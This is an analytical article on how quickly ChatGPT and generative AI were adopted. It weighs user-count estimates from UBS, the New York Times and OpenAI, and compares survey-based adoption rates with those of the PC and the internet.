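# How fast generative AI spread compared with earlier technologies

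## How ChatGPT was credited with 100 million users in two months

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI that answers typed requests in fluent text. OpenAI released it to the public, free of charge, on 30 November 2022. It is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The underlying technology had existed for several years. Chow (2023), in *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram*, attributed the chatbot's popularity to its simple text box, its flexibility and the fact that companies such as Google had kept similar systems from the public. By early February 2023 news outlets were calling ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history, based on a single estimate by the Swiss bank UBS.

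An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that says it uses a technology, or that records show using it. Daily, weekly and monthly active users are the numbers of people who used a service at least once in a day, a week or a month, so a service's monthly figure can never be smaller than its weekly one. A unique visitor is a browser or device that a measuring firm counts once in a given period, however often it returns, so one person with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice. Intensity of use is how often and for how long people use a technology, as distinct from whether they use it at all.

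A diffusion curve plots the share of a population that has adopted a technology at each time after its launch. It is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening once few people are left to adopt the technology. A discontinuity is a jump that puts a measure years ahead of its earlier trend. Growth can be very fast without being a discontinuity if earlier products were already spreading faster and faster. A reference class is the set of earlier technologies or products that someone compares a new one with. UBS's reference class for ChatGPT was consumer internet apps.

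### The UBS estimate

In a note published on 1 February 2023, UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after launch, according to the Reuters report *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Inquirer Business, 2023). Looking back over 20 years, the bank's analysts wrote, "We cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app." Reuters also cited data from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower, according to which TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years.

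The note relied on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million unique visitors a day in January. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT May Be the Fastest Growing App in History* gives UBS's December figures as about 57 million monthly users and six million daily users. Gizmodo asked UBS for the analysis and got no reply, so it is unclear how the bank reached 100 million. It may have taken a monthly figure directly from Similarweb or scaled one up from the daily numbers.

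Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million visitor-days. Spread over 100 million people, that is an average of four days each in the month (the December figures give a little over three). That sounds reasonable for a novelty that many people tried once or twice, but the monthly total depends heavily on this average. If people had visited on eight days each, the same daily traffic would have meant only 50 million users.

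Visits are yet another measure, and their totals are much larger. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, a post on Similarweb's own site, reported about 25 million visits a day in the last week of January, with a peak of 28 million visits from 15.7 million unique visitors on 31 January. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* put the total for the whole month at 667 million. TechRound presented a nearly identical number of visits as "672 million users", which would have been about one in twelve people worldwide.

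Similarweb says it bases its estimates on four kinds of input: analytics shared by website and app owners, anonymous traffic records from its own products on millions of devices, public data, and data from partner companies. It then uses statistical models to extrapolate from these inputs to the whole internet. If a site's owner shares no analytics, the estimate depends on the other three inputs and the models.

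Two things could have made the ChatGPT figure too high. First, Similarweb counts devices and, as its *Unique Visitors* explains, adds desktop and mobile visitors together without removing duplicates, so anyone who tried ChatGPT on both a laptop and a phone was counted twice. Second, ChatGPT was so overloaded that winter that it often showed people a notice saying it was at capacity. People who saw the notice and gave up had visited the site but had hardly used the chatbot.

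The best test of Similarweb's accuracy suggests instead that it underestimates traffic. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) compared Similarweb's estimates for 86 websites with those of Google Analytics, which runs on the site itself and records each visit. Using monthly figures averaged over a year, the paper found that Similarweb's estimates were on average 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors. Similarweb gave the lower count of unique visitors for 82 of the 86 sites. The two services ranked the sites in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.967 for unique visitors).

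I think most statisticians would agree that it would be a mistake to apply that average gap to ChatGPT and raise January's figure from 100 million to about 163 million.

 

Google Analytics counts browser cookies (small files that a site stores on a visitor's device), so its totals are higher than the number of real people. Jansen and colleagues excluded five other sites where Google Analytics and Similarweb differed by orders of magnitude. They also studied year-long averages, whereas ChatGPT was a two-month-old site whose traffic was growing by 3.4% a day. Earlier comparisons they review found Similarweb too high in some cases and too low in others, so this kind of evidence can't establish whether its estimate for ChatGPT was too high or too low.

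### The New York Times figure

Two days after the UBS note, a much smaller number appeared. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote on 3 February 2023 that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the figures. (Tony (2023), in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reprints the column in full on a City University of New York blog.)

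Different definitions of a user might explain the gap between 30 million and 100 million users, but they cannot explain the gap in traffic. Roose's figure of five million visits a day is well below Similarweb's estimates of 13 million daily visitors and 25 million daily visits, and a site cannot have fewer visits than visitors. Old numbers from Roose's sources would not explain much of the difference either. At 3.4% growth a day, Similarweb's estimate for a month earlier would still have been about nine million visits a day.

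The programmer and blogger Simon Willison sided with the Times in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, calling the newspaper's figure "a much more reliable number" because Similarweb estimates traffic from information that some browser extensions collect. His description leaves out Similarweb's other inputs, but his main point seems right, because people who have seen a company's own figures are better placed to know its usage than a firm that extrapolates from outside.

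But the Times figure has weaknesses too. The sources were anonymous, and the column doesn't date the count or define "users". OpenAI declined to comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also trying to play down the growth at the time. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. Insiders may therefore have had some reason to give a low number, though nothing in the column suggests that its two sources understated theirs.

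### What OpenAI's later count settles

OpenAI itself provided a firmer limit. On 6 November 2023, Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users, according to *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* (Brady, 2023). Everyone who uses a service in a given week also counts towards its monthly total, so ChatGPT had at least 100 million monthly users by then, a little over eleven months after launch.

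ChatGPT therefore took between about two months, if UBS was right, and about eleven months to reach 100 million monthly users. Eleven months is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower, since some people use a chatbot every month but not every week. The range is hard to narrow further because growth in between was uneven. Fortune (2023) reported Similarweb estimates that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7% in June 2023 and unique visitors by 5.7%.

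Even the slow end of the range is much shorter than the two and a half years Instagram took to reach 100 million users, but it is not shorter than TikTok's nine months. ChatGPT may well have been faster than TikTok, but only if the UBS estimate is correct or close to it.

Roose noted that Instagram took nearly a year to get its first 10 million users. Even at the lower figure of 30 million after two months, ChatGPT had gained three times as many users in about a sixth of the time.

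### Whether it was the fastest ever

Two other products reached 100 million faster, by other measures. Pokémon Go, a phone game released in July 2016, passed 100 million downloads in about a month. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in July 2023, passed 100 million sign-ups in five days.

| Product | What reached 100 million | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | Sign-ups | 5 days |
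| Pokémon Go | Downloads | About 1 month |
| ChatGPT (UBS estimate) | Monthly active users | 2 months |
| ChatGPT (limit from OpenAI's weekly count) | Monthly active users | At most about 11 months |
| TikTok | Users, by Sensor Tower's estimate | About 9 months from global launch |
| Instagram | Users, by Sensor Tower's estimate | 2½ years |

People usually defend ChatGPT's record by pointing out that sign-ups and downloads are not active users, but this distinction matters less in a product's first weeks. Anyone who signs up for Threads has used it at least once that month, which is enough to count as a monthly active user. By that definition, Threads had roughly 100 million monthly users within a week and took the record from ChatGPT. Downloads are a looser measure, since some people install a game twice or never open it, but Pokémon Go probably still came close to 100 million players in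 its first month or soon after, more than six years before UBS wrote its note.

The distinction between sign-ups and monthly users matters more once people who joined out of curiosity have stopped using a service. In October 2023 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Threads had just under 100 million monthly users, so three more months of sign-ups had not made up for the people who left. Threads also had an advantage that ChatGPT lacked, because anyone with an Instagram account could use it to join in a few taps. If the UBS estimate is roughly right, it is defensible to say that ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier stand-alone internet service outside games.

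### Growth since 2023

OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users reached 200 million in August 2024, double the figure of the previous November (Willison, 2024). Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, put it at 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 700 million that August (quoted in Willison, 2025). The count stood at 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and OpenAI announced on 31 July that it had passed a billion active users. The newest figure, from early December 2026, is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. It comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg.

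The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025.

ChatGPT's growth has become steadier. ChatGPT added about 500 million weekly users in the year to August 2025, multiplying its base by 3.5. It had added roughly another 500 million by September 2026, when OpenAI first announced the 1.2 billion, but that increased the base by only about 70%. A roughly constant number of new users each month matches the steep middle of an S-shaped diffusion curve.

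However, these figures count accounts and browsers, which only approximate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and outside academics. OpenAI counts logged-in users by their login credentials and logged-out users by their browser cookies. Someone who has two accounts, or who uses ChatGPT on two devices without logging in, can be counted twice. It is also unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out users in its public figures, so part of the growth between two announcements could reflect a wider count. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many separate people the 1.2 billion represents.

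Web traffic, which UBS used for its estimate, has since become a worse guide to ChatGPT's use. In January 2023 ChatGPT had no phone app, so website visits captured nearly all of its use. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users grew about threefold. Epoch AI suggests that people had moved to the app, which Similarweb's web figures miss. People downloaded the app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that web traffic in January 2026 was still below its October 2025 peak, so an analyst using web traffic alone would have concluded that ChatGPT was losing users, although OpenAI's weekly count was rising towards 900 million.

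## The survey that compared generative AI with the PC and the internet

OpenAI's user counts cannot show what share of a country's people use generative AI, since they cover the whole world and count some people twice. Surveys can estimate that share by asking people directly. The economists Alexander Bick (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis), Adam Blandin (Vanderbilt University) and David Deming (Harvard University) run the main US survey on the subject. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they estimated that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. By their estimate, the internet had reached only 20% after two years, and the personal computer (PC) 20% after three.

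The survey's estimate for late 2024 has since been raised to 45%, and in August 2026 the figure was 60.8%. Generative AI's lead over the PC is large whichever figures are used, but its early lead over the internet was probably smaller than the original comparison suggested.

### How the survey works

Bick and colleagues added questions about generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. The survey company Qualtrics finds the respondents in a panel of about 15 million people who answer questionnaires for money. The economists paid $6.90 per completed questionnaire, and the respondent got 30% to 50% of it. They ran a smaller pilot in June 2024, then collected 5,014 responses in August and 5,329 in November.

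A panel like this is not a random sample of the population, so the survey needs two corrections. First, Qualtrics aims its invitations so that respondents roughly match the country in age, gender, race, education, income and region. Gaps remain, and in August 2024 people aged 18 to 24 made up 8% of respondents but 15% of the population. Second, Bick and colleagues weight the responses so that people from underrepresented groups count for more. They use a method called raking, which adjusts the weights to match figures from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, on one characteristic at a time, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them.

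Weighting can correct only for characteristics the economists know about each respondent. As a check, they compared the panel's weekly earnings, which they had not used in the weighting, with government data and found similar distributions. That makes it less likely that the panel is full of people with unusual jobs or incomes, but its members could still be keener on chatbots than other people are.

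Respondents first read a definition of generative AI with three examples (ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney) and said whether they had heard of it. Anyone who said no skipped the remaining questions. Everyone else with a job answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then a similar question about use outside work. Anyone who answered yes to either question counted as a user.

The wording follows a question in the October 1984 Current Population Survey, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" That survey also asked about computer use at home. The Census Bureau repeated these computer questions in 1989, 1993 and 1997 and kept the basic ones fairly constant. Copying them matters because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. The Harvard Gazette (2024), for example, described the August result as the share of adults who "had used" generative AI. Someone who tried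 ChatGPT once in 2023 and never used it again would fit that description, but could truthfully answer no to the question Bick and colleagues asked.

The question closely matches the one from 1984, but Bick and colleagues asked about use "outside your job" rather than "at home" because people use chatbots on their phones wherever they are. The broader phrase may include a few more users.

To compare speeds, the researchers also needed a starting date for each technology, and they chose the release of its first mass-market product. For the PC this was August 1981, when IBM released its Personal Computer. For the internet it was April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its backbone network and allowed the internet to carry commercial traffic. For generative AI it was November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They acknowledge in a footnote that they based the dates partly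 on answers from ChatGPT, and that an earlier date for the PC, such as 1977, would make its spread look slower.

### The first results

| | Generative AI, year 2 (August 2024) | PC, year 3 (1984) | Internet, year 2 (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.4% | 20% | 20% |
| At work (share of employed people) | 28.0% | 25% | No data |
| Outside work | 32.7% | 5% | No data |

Nearly all of generative AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. At work, the two technologies' adoption rates were only three percentage points apart. In 1984 computers were expensive and few people had one at home, whereas anyone with a phone or a laptop could use ChatGPT for free.

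Two features of the PC data suggest that the true gap at work was wider. The government first asked about computers in 1984, so the PC had an extra year to spread in this comparison. The 1984 question also covered computers of any kind, so some people who said yes must have been using terminals connected to larger machines, which many companies had installed before the IBM PC existed.

The early users of generative AI at work were similar to those of the PC, except in gender. About 40% of workers with a university degree used generative AI at work in 2024, twice the rate among those without one, and the figures for PCs in 1984 were almost identical. But men were more likely than women to use generative AI at work (32% against 23%), while in 1984 women were more likely to use a PC (30% against 22%), probably because so many women worked as secretaries and office administrators.

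### Why the estimate for 2024 rose to 45%

The headline figure hardly changed for most of a year. In February 2025, Bick and colleagues combined the August and November surveys and put adoption at 39.6% overall and 26.5% at work. They concluded that generative AI had spread "as fast as" the PC at work and faster than the PC and the internet overall. Their June 2025 draft still put overall adoption at nearly 40%, but the October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gave 45% for the same two surveys.

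The change came from an experiment that Bick and colleagues describe in the paper's online appendix. In August 2025 they randomly split their respondents into two groups. The first group got the old questionnaire, in which they were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI. The second group went straight to the question about use, and those who said they didn't use it could then give never having heard of it as a reason. In the first group 79.6% had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share in each group used it.

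The new order therefore increased the number of reported users. If 88.4% of people say they have heard of generative AI instead of 79.6%, and the same share of them use it, measured adoption rises by about a ninth, from 39.6% to 44%. Bick and colleagues suggest that some people falsely denied having heard of generative AI because they guessed that answering no would get them fewer questions, which seems plausible in a paid survey. They then reweighted the 2024 responses so that users counted for more, which added five to six percentage points.

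The corrected figure of 45% is probably nearer the truth than 39%, but it's less certain than a direct measurement would have been. Because respondents were randomly assigned, the order of the questions very likely caused the difference in answers. The experiment can't show which order gives the truer answer, although asking about use straight away is closer to the 1984 survey. Applying the correction to 2024 also assumes that people dodged the question as often then as they did in August 2025. Bick and colleagues point out that 79.4% said they had heard of generative AI in August 2024, almost the same as a year later. But the February 2025 version of their paper gave 74.5% for August and November 2024 together, and the appendix does not explain the discrepancy.

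The journal *Management Science* published *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* in 2026. This version says that adoption at work has been "faster than" that of the PC. The October 2025 revision already had the higher estimate but still said "as fast as", and the appendix doesn't explain the later change. The corrected figures support the stronger claim, putting use of generative AI at work at 33.3% in August 2024 and 31.0% in November, compared with 25% for PCs in 1984.

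### Growth to 2026

The economists have repeated the survey every quarter, and the St. Louis Fed posts the results on its data site, FRED. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* rises about ten points a year, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 54.5% a year later and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The newest figure, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, is 60.8% for August 2026, but chance alone can easily produce a one-point drop in a survey of about 5,000 people.

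Work and private use both contributed to the growth. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, use outside work grew from 45.9% to 54.8% of working-age adults, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. Use at work grew from 35.1% to 45.2% of employed adults over the same period, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, dates the last of these surveys to May.

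In August 2026, however, the tracker put use at work at 40.5%, almost five points lower than three months earlier. A fall that large is hard to explain by chance, assuming the 2026 surveys were about as large as those of 2024. Summer holidays are not an obvious explanation either, since use at work rose between the spring and summer surveys of 2025. One survey is not enough to establish a decline. But according to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs needed, and the latest figure for use at work is below that level.

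### Whether an online panel overstates use

People who answer online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with online tools than others. To test this, Bick and colleagues put their questions into a second online survey, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which recruits respondents through a different company. In that survey, in December 2024, generative AI use was 40.7% overall and 27.1% at work, compared with 39.6% and 26.5% in their own survey before the correction. The estimate therefore does not depend on Qualtrics in particular, but both surveys recruit online and could share the same bias.

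A better test is to compare the results with a survey that does not recruit online. The Pew Research Center draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. In February 2024 it found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 32% in August and November, after correcting an initial figure of 29%. Pew's question was broader, since it included people who had tried ChatGPT and stopped. Real growth over the six to nine months between the surveys could explain the gap, but Bick and colleagues' survey could also modestly overstate use.

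Newer Census Bureau data also suggest that the survey by Bick and colleagues somewhat overstates use. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in June 2025, 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Household use should be much higher than individual use, but Bick and colleagues put individual use at 52% that spring and 55% that summer. The figures are close partly because the Census Bureau's includes people over 64, who use these tools much less.

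Surveys of companies give far lower numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 41% of workers who used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025 with a Census Bureau estimate that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. Both figures can be right, because many employees use chatbots that their employer hasn't formally adopted, and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a company with 50,000 staff.

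### How much faster generative AI spread

The PC is easier to compare with generative AI than the internet is, because its historical figures come from the survey whose questions Bick and colleagues copied. The Census Bureau found that 18% of all adults used a computer in 1984, 36% in 1993 and about half in 1997, according to ClickZ's *Computer, Internet Use Up Among Americans*. Computers took roughly 16 years from the release of the IBM PC to reach half of adults. Generative AI passed half of working-age adults in the second quarter of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Leaving out people over 64 makes generative AI's spread look a little faster, but it cannot explain a gap of more than 13 years.

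Internet use before 2001 is harder to measure because the government survey did not yet include the question that Bick and colleagues use. For those years they rely on the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which estimated internet use partly from the number of subscribers. Its figures cover people of all ages, including small children. The World Bank's *Internet users for the United States* reproduces these figures and gives 21.6% for 1997, which is the source of the 20% figure for internet use after two years.

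Surveys of adults found many more people online. Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007) gives 23% for 1996, 36% for 1997 and 41% for 1998. If 36% is right for the internet's second year, the original 39.4% for generative AI was only slightly higher, and even the corrected figure is only about ten points higher.

But 36% looks too high. According to ClickZ, the government's own survey found in October 1997 that one in five people aged three and over, or 57 million, used the internet. Even if all 57 million had been adults, fewer than 30% of adults would have been online.

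The years in which the sources overlap allow a rough correction. Bick and colleagues describe their two internet series as closely aligned, but for 2001 the World Bank's figure is 49%, while the government survey's is about 60% of people aged 18 to 64. Roughly half of that difference is due to age, since Internet News' *U.S. Internet Population Continues to Grow* (2002) reported a government finding that 54% of the whole population was online in September 2001. If the World Bank's 1997 figure was too low by the same proportion, about 26% of working-age adults were online that year, and generative AI's 46% after two years would be about 1.8 times the internet's share instead of more than double.

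| Years after launch | Generative AI, ages 18–64 | Internet, all ages (World Bank) | Internet, adults (Pew Research Center) | Computers, ages 18–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% (November 2024) | 21.6% (1997) | 36% (1997) | No data |
| 3 | 55.9% (November 2025) | 30.1% (1998) | 41% (1998) | 20% (1984) |

The time each technology took to reach 60% is a more reliable comparison, because a government survey was measuring internet use in the same age group by the time the internet reached that level. Generative AI passed 60% between the first and second quarters of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet reached about 60% of people aged 18 to 64 in 2001, a little over six years after April 1995. In the World Bank's all-ages series, it took between seven and eight years. On either measure, generative AI spread roughly twice as fast. If the online panel overstates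 use by five points, generative AI has not quite reached 60% yet, but it would have to take until early 2029 to be as slow as the internet.

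## Awareness, occasional use and frequent use in the polls

The comparison with the PC and the internet counts everyone who says they use generative AI, whether they use it ten times a day or twice a month. Other polls count everyone who has heard of a tool, or only those who use it daily, and news reports tend to call all of these adoption. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that, in February 2026, 87% of US adults had heard of AI chatbots, 49% used one and 24% used one every day.

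### Hearing about ChatGPT and the internet

Pew Research Center first asked Americans about ChatGPT in mid-March 2023, fifteen weeks after its release. *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 58% had heard of it and 14% had tried it. Most of the 58% had heard only "a little". Awareness rose with education, from 41% of adults with a high school education or less to about 79% of those with a postgraduate degree.

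The internet was at a similar stage in mid-1995. *Technology in the American Household* (1995), a telephone survey of 3,603 adults by Pew's predecessor, the Times Mirror Center for The People & The Press, found that 14% went online and 42% had never heard of the internet or were not sure what it was. In March 2023, 42% had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the questions differed. In 1995, interviewers asked "Have you ever heard of the Internet?" and then asked anyone who said yes to explain what it was. The 42% from that poll therefore probably includes people who knew the word but couldn't say what it meant. Pew didn't ask for an explanation in 2023. Pew Research Center later described the 1995 result as 42% who "had never heard of the internet". The 14% who went online in 1995 included people who dialed into an office computer or a bulletin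 board, and only 3% of adults had ever used the World Wide Web.

ChatGPT reached this level of awareness in fifteen weeks, while the Web was already two years old in 1995 and the internet much older. But fast-growing awareness is weak evidence that people will take up a tool equally fast, because hearing about a product takes no effort and ChatGPT was constantly in the news.

### From hearing about it to using it

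| Pew survey | Had heard of ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 58% | 14% |
| July 2023 | 72% | 18% |
| February–March 2024 | 66% | 23% |
| February–March 2025 | 80% | 34% |
| February 2026 | No data | 44% (new wording) |

Between March 2023 and early 2025, the share of adults who had heard of ChatGPT grew by a factor of 1.4. Among those who had heard of it, the share who had used it grew faster, from about 24% to 43%. Most of the growth in use therefore came from people trying a tool they already knew about.

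Few people can have forgotten about ChatGPT between July 2023 and early 2024, so the drop in awareness over those months suggests that the awareness figures can be off by several points. Such an error also affects the figures for use, because until 2025 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT whether they had used it. If awareness had stayed at 72% in early 2024, and the same share of people who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, the figure for use would have been 25% instead of 23%.

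Pew changed its question in 2026. It had previously asked only some respondents, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" It now asks everyone which of several chatbots, including ChatGPT, they "ever use". The new wording should lower the figure because it leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. Asking everyone should raise it, as it did by about a ninth when Bick and colleagues dropped a similar filter. If Pew's filter excluded the same share of users, the 2025 figure would have been about 38% without it, and the rise to 44% in 2026 would be six points instead of ten. Growth in current users would be larger than that if many of the people counted in 2025 had already stopped using ChatGPT.

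Nobody knows which effect was stronger, so we can't tell from the last change in the series whether growth sped up or slowed down. The longer trend is more reliable, since use nearly doubled from 18% to 34% under the old wording alone. Pew's figures for chatbots in general, which rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, also span the change in wording.

The change may also have distorted the pattern by age. According to the appendix to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), use of ChatGPT rose from 10% to 19% between 2025 and 2026 among people aged 65 and over, but only from 58% to 61% among adults under 30. There may be few young adults left who are likely to start using it. Young adults may also include the most people who once tried ChatGPT and no longer use it, and the 2026 figures exclude those people.

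Questions about "AI" in general are harder still to interpret. In *AI metrics*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans notes that people might take the term to include Snapchat filters or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. When Pew asked in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 28% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, and most of them can't have meant chatbots. The figure was 36% in February 2026, when only 16% used a chatbot that often. Awareness of AI was already 85% in December 2022, so it had little room to grow.

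Even the narrower term "generative AI" is ambiguous. In the 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while 49% said they use chatbots. These summaries are generative AI by the usual definition, but many people who read them probably wouldn't say they use it.

### The dispute over intensity of use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, called the first version of the paper by Bick and colleagues a "hype case study". As Goldman (2024) reported in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*, Narayanan objected that the paper's headline figure of 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick once in the past month. Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan called this "a glacial pace of adoption" compared with what AI's boosters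 had predicted, and added that people who spent thousands of dollars on early PCs didn't use them just once a month.

Most people who used generative AI in August 2024 had used it in the previous week, which weakens part of this criticism. Bick and colleagues found that 28% of workers used it for their jobs and 24.1% had done so that week, or 86% of those who used it at work. Outside work, the share was 79%.

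The point about hours is stronger, because a technology that assists 2% of work can't yet have changed the economy much, however many people have tried it. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan converts the assisted hours into a productivity gain of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. This in effect assumes that people get a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI. Narayanan uses the figures to argue that AI's effects on the economy will take decades to unfold.

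But this doesn't contradict the claim that generative AI spread faster than the PC. Narayanan compared AI use with the predictions of AI's boosters, while Bick and colleagues compared it with early PC use, and nobody has an estimate of the share of work hours that PCs assisted in 1984. That year's Current Population Survey asked only yes-or-no questions about computers, so an accountant who worked on a spreadsheet all day and a manager who looked up one figure a month would have given the same answer.

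Narayanan may still be right that early PC users were heavier users, although the 1984 survey can't show it. Many of them were secretaries, who probably typed for much of the day, and anyone who had bought an expensive machine had a reason to use it.

The 1995 Times Mirror survey did ask about frequency, though only for computers at home and for going online:

| | Use it at all | Use it at least weekly | Use it daily | Daily users as a share of all users |
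|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer, 1995 | 32% | 25% | 7% | 22% |
| Going online, 1995 | 14% | 10% | 3.5% | 25% |
| AI chatbots, February 2026 | 49% | At least 34% | 24% | 49% |

About four in five people who used a home computer did so at least weekly, so Narayanan is right that using one only once a month was unusual. But fourteen years after IBM released its PC, only about one in five used their home computer every day. Just over three years after ChatGPT appeared, a larger share of chatbot users use one every day.

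The comparison favors chatbots in some ways. Going online in 1995 usually meant tying up a phone line and often paying for the time, whereas a chatbot is always available on a phone. The figures for home computers also leave out office computers, which people probably used more. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that generative AI's users are unusually casual by the standards of earlier technologies, at least outside work.

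### Hours of work

The estimated share of work hours assisted by generative AI has risen since Narayanan's criticism. It was 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026). Workers' own estimates of the time saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours.

In the current series, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI grew by about half, from 4.1% around late 2024 to 6.3%. Survey respondents choose from ranges of hours, which give a lower and an upper limit for each person, and the published series reports the midpoint, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours*. The original estimate was 0.5% to 3.5%, with a midpoint of 2%, and Bick and colleagues later gave a range of 1% to 5% for late 2024, with a midpoint of 3%. The apparent tripling from 2% to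 6.3% is misleading because much of the increase from 2% to 4.1% probably comes from changes in method, including the reweighting that raised the estimated number of users.

Most of that growth came from new users. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period. Dividing assisted hours by weekly users suggests that the average weekly user had help from AI for about 15% of their working time in late 2024 and 16% in 2026, or around six hours in a 40-hour week. Existing users may have increased their use while lighter new users pulled the average down, but the published averages can't separate the two effects.

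Whichever estimate is used, people still do more than nine-tenths of their work without generative AI.

### Why weekly users don't return every day

In *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (2025), Evans wrote that between 5% and 15% of people were using generative AI every day, while at least twice as many knew how to use it but found a reason to do so only about once a week. Evans asked whether ChatGPT was really working for people who used it only once a week, and noted that Sam Altman always cited the number of weekly users, although people who build social media apps had long since learned to care about daily users.

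Evans offered three possible explanations. Habits might take time to form. The technology might still lack the right product, as mobile internet did before the iPhone. Or chatbots might suit only some people, and everyone else would use the technology as a feature inside other software.

Pew's newer figures fit the idea that habits take time to form. In February 2026, 24% of adults used chatbots daily, 10% several times a week and 15% less often. Some of that last group must use them about once a week, so daily users made up between half and 70% of weekly users, whereas Evans's figures implied half at most. The surveys differ, so comparing them doesn't measure the change precisely, but 24% is well above the range Evans gave.

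These figures probably understate how many people use a chatbot on a given day, which is what companies' daily counts measure. In the 1995 survey, 7% of adults said they used their home computer every day, but 14% had used one the day before.

The evidence that use is becoming more habitual is weaker for work. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey, and 35.2% used it at least once. Both shares had grown by about a third in a year, so daily users were still about a third of weekly users. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a higher ratio for August 2026, with 16% of employees using AI daily and 32% at least a few times a week, but Gallup asked about all AI and used different frequency categories.

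*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points to another reason why use at work adds up to so few hours. The researchers surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, from a US Labor Department-sponsored database. Workers picked the tasks they performed and then those for which they regularly used generative AI.

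The study describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". At least one in five workers used generative AI in more than 80% of occupations, but a majority used it in only 40% of occupations. Fewer than 3% of individual tasks had adoption rates above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. Even reading documents to gather technical information, one of the most common uses, had an adoption rate of only 61%.

"Shallow" here means that many people who do the same work don't use AI for it. The term doesn't describe how often the others use it, so the study supports Narayanan's view of how far generative AI has spread through the workplace more than it supports the view that its users are casual.

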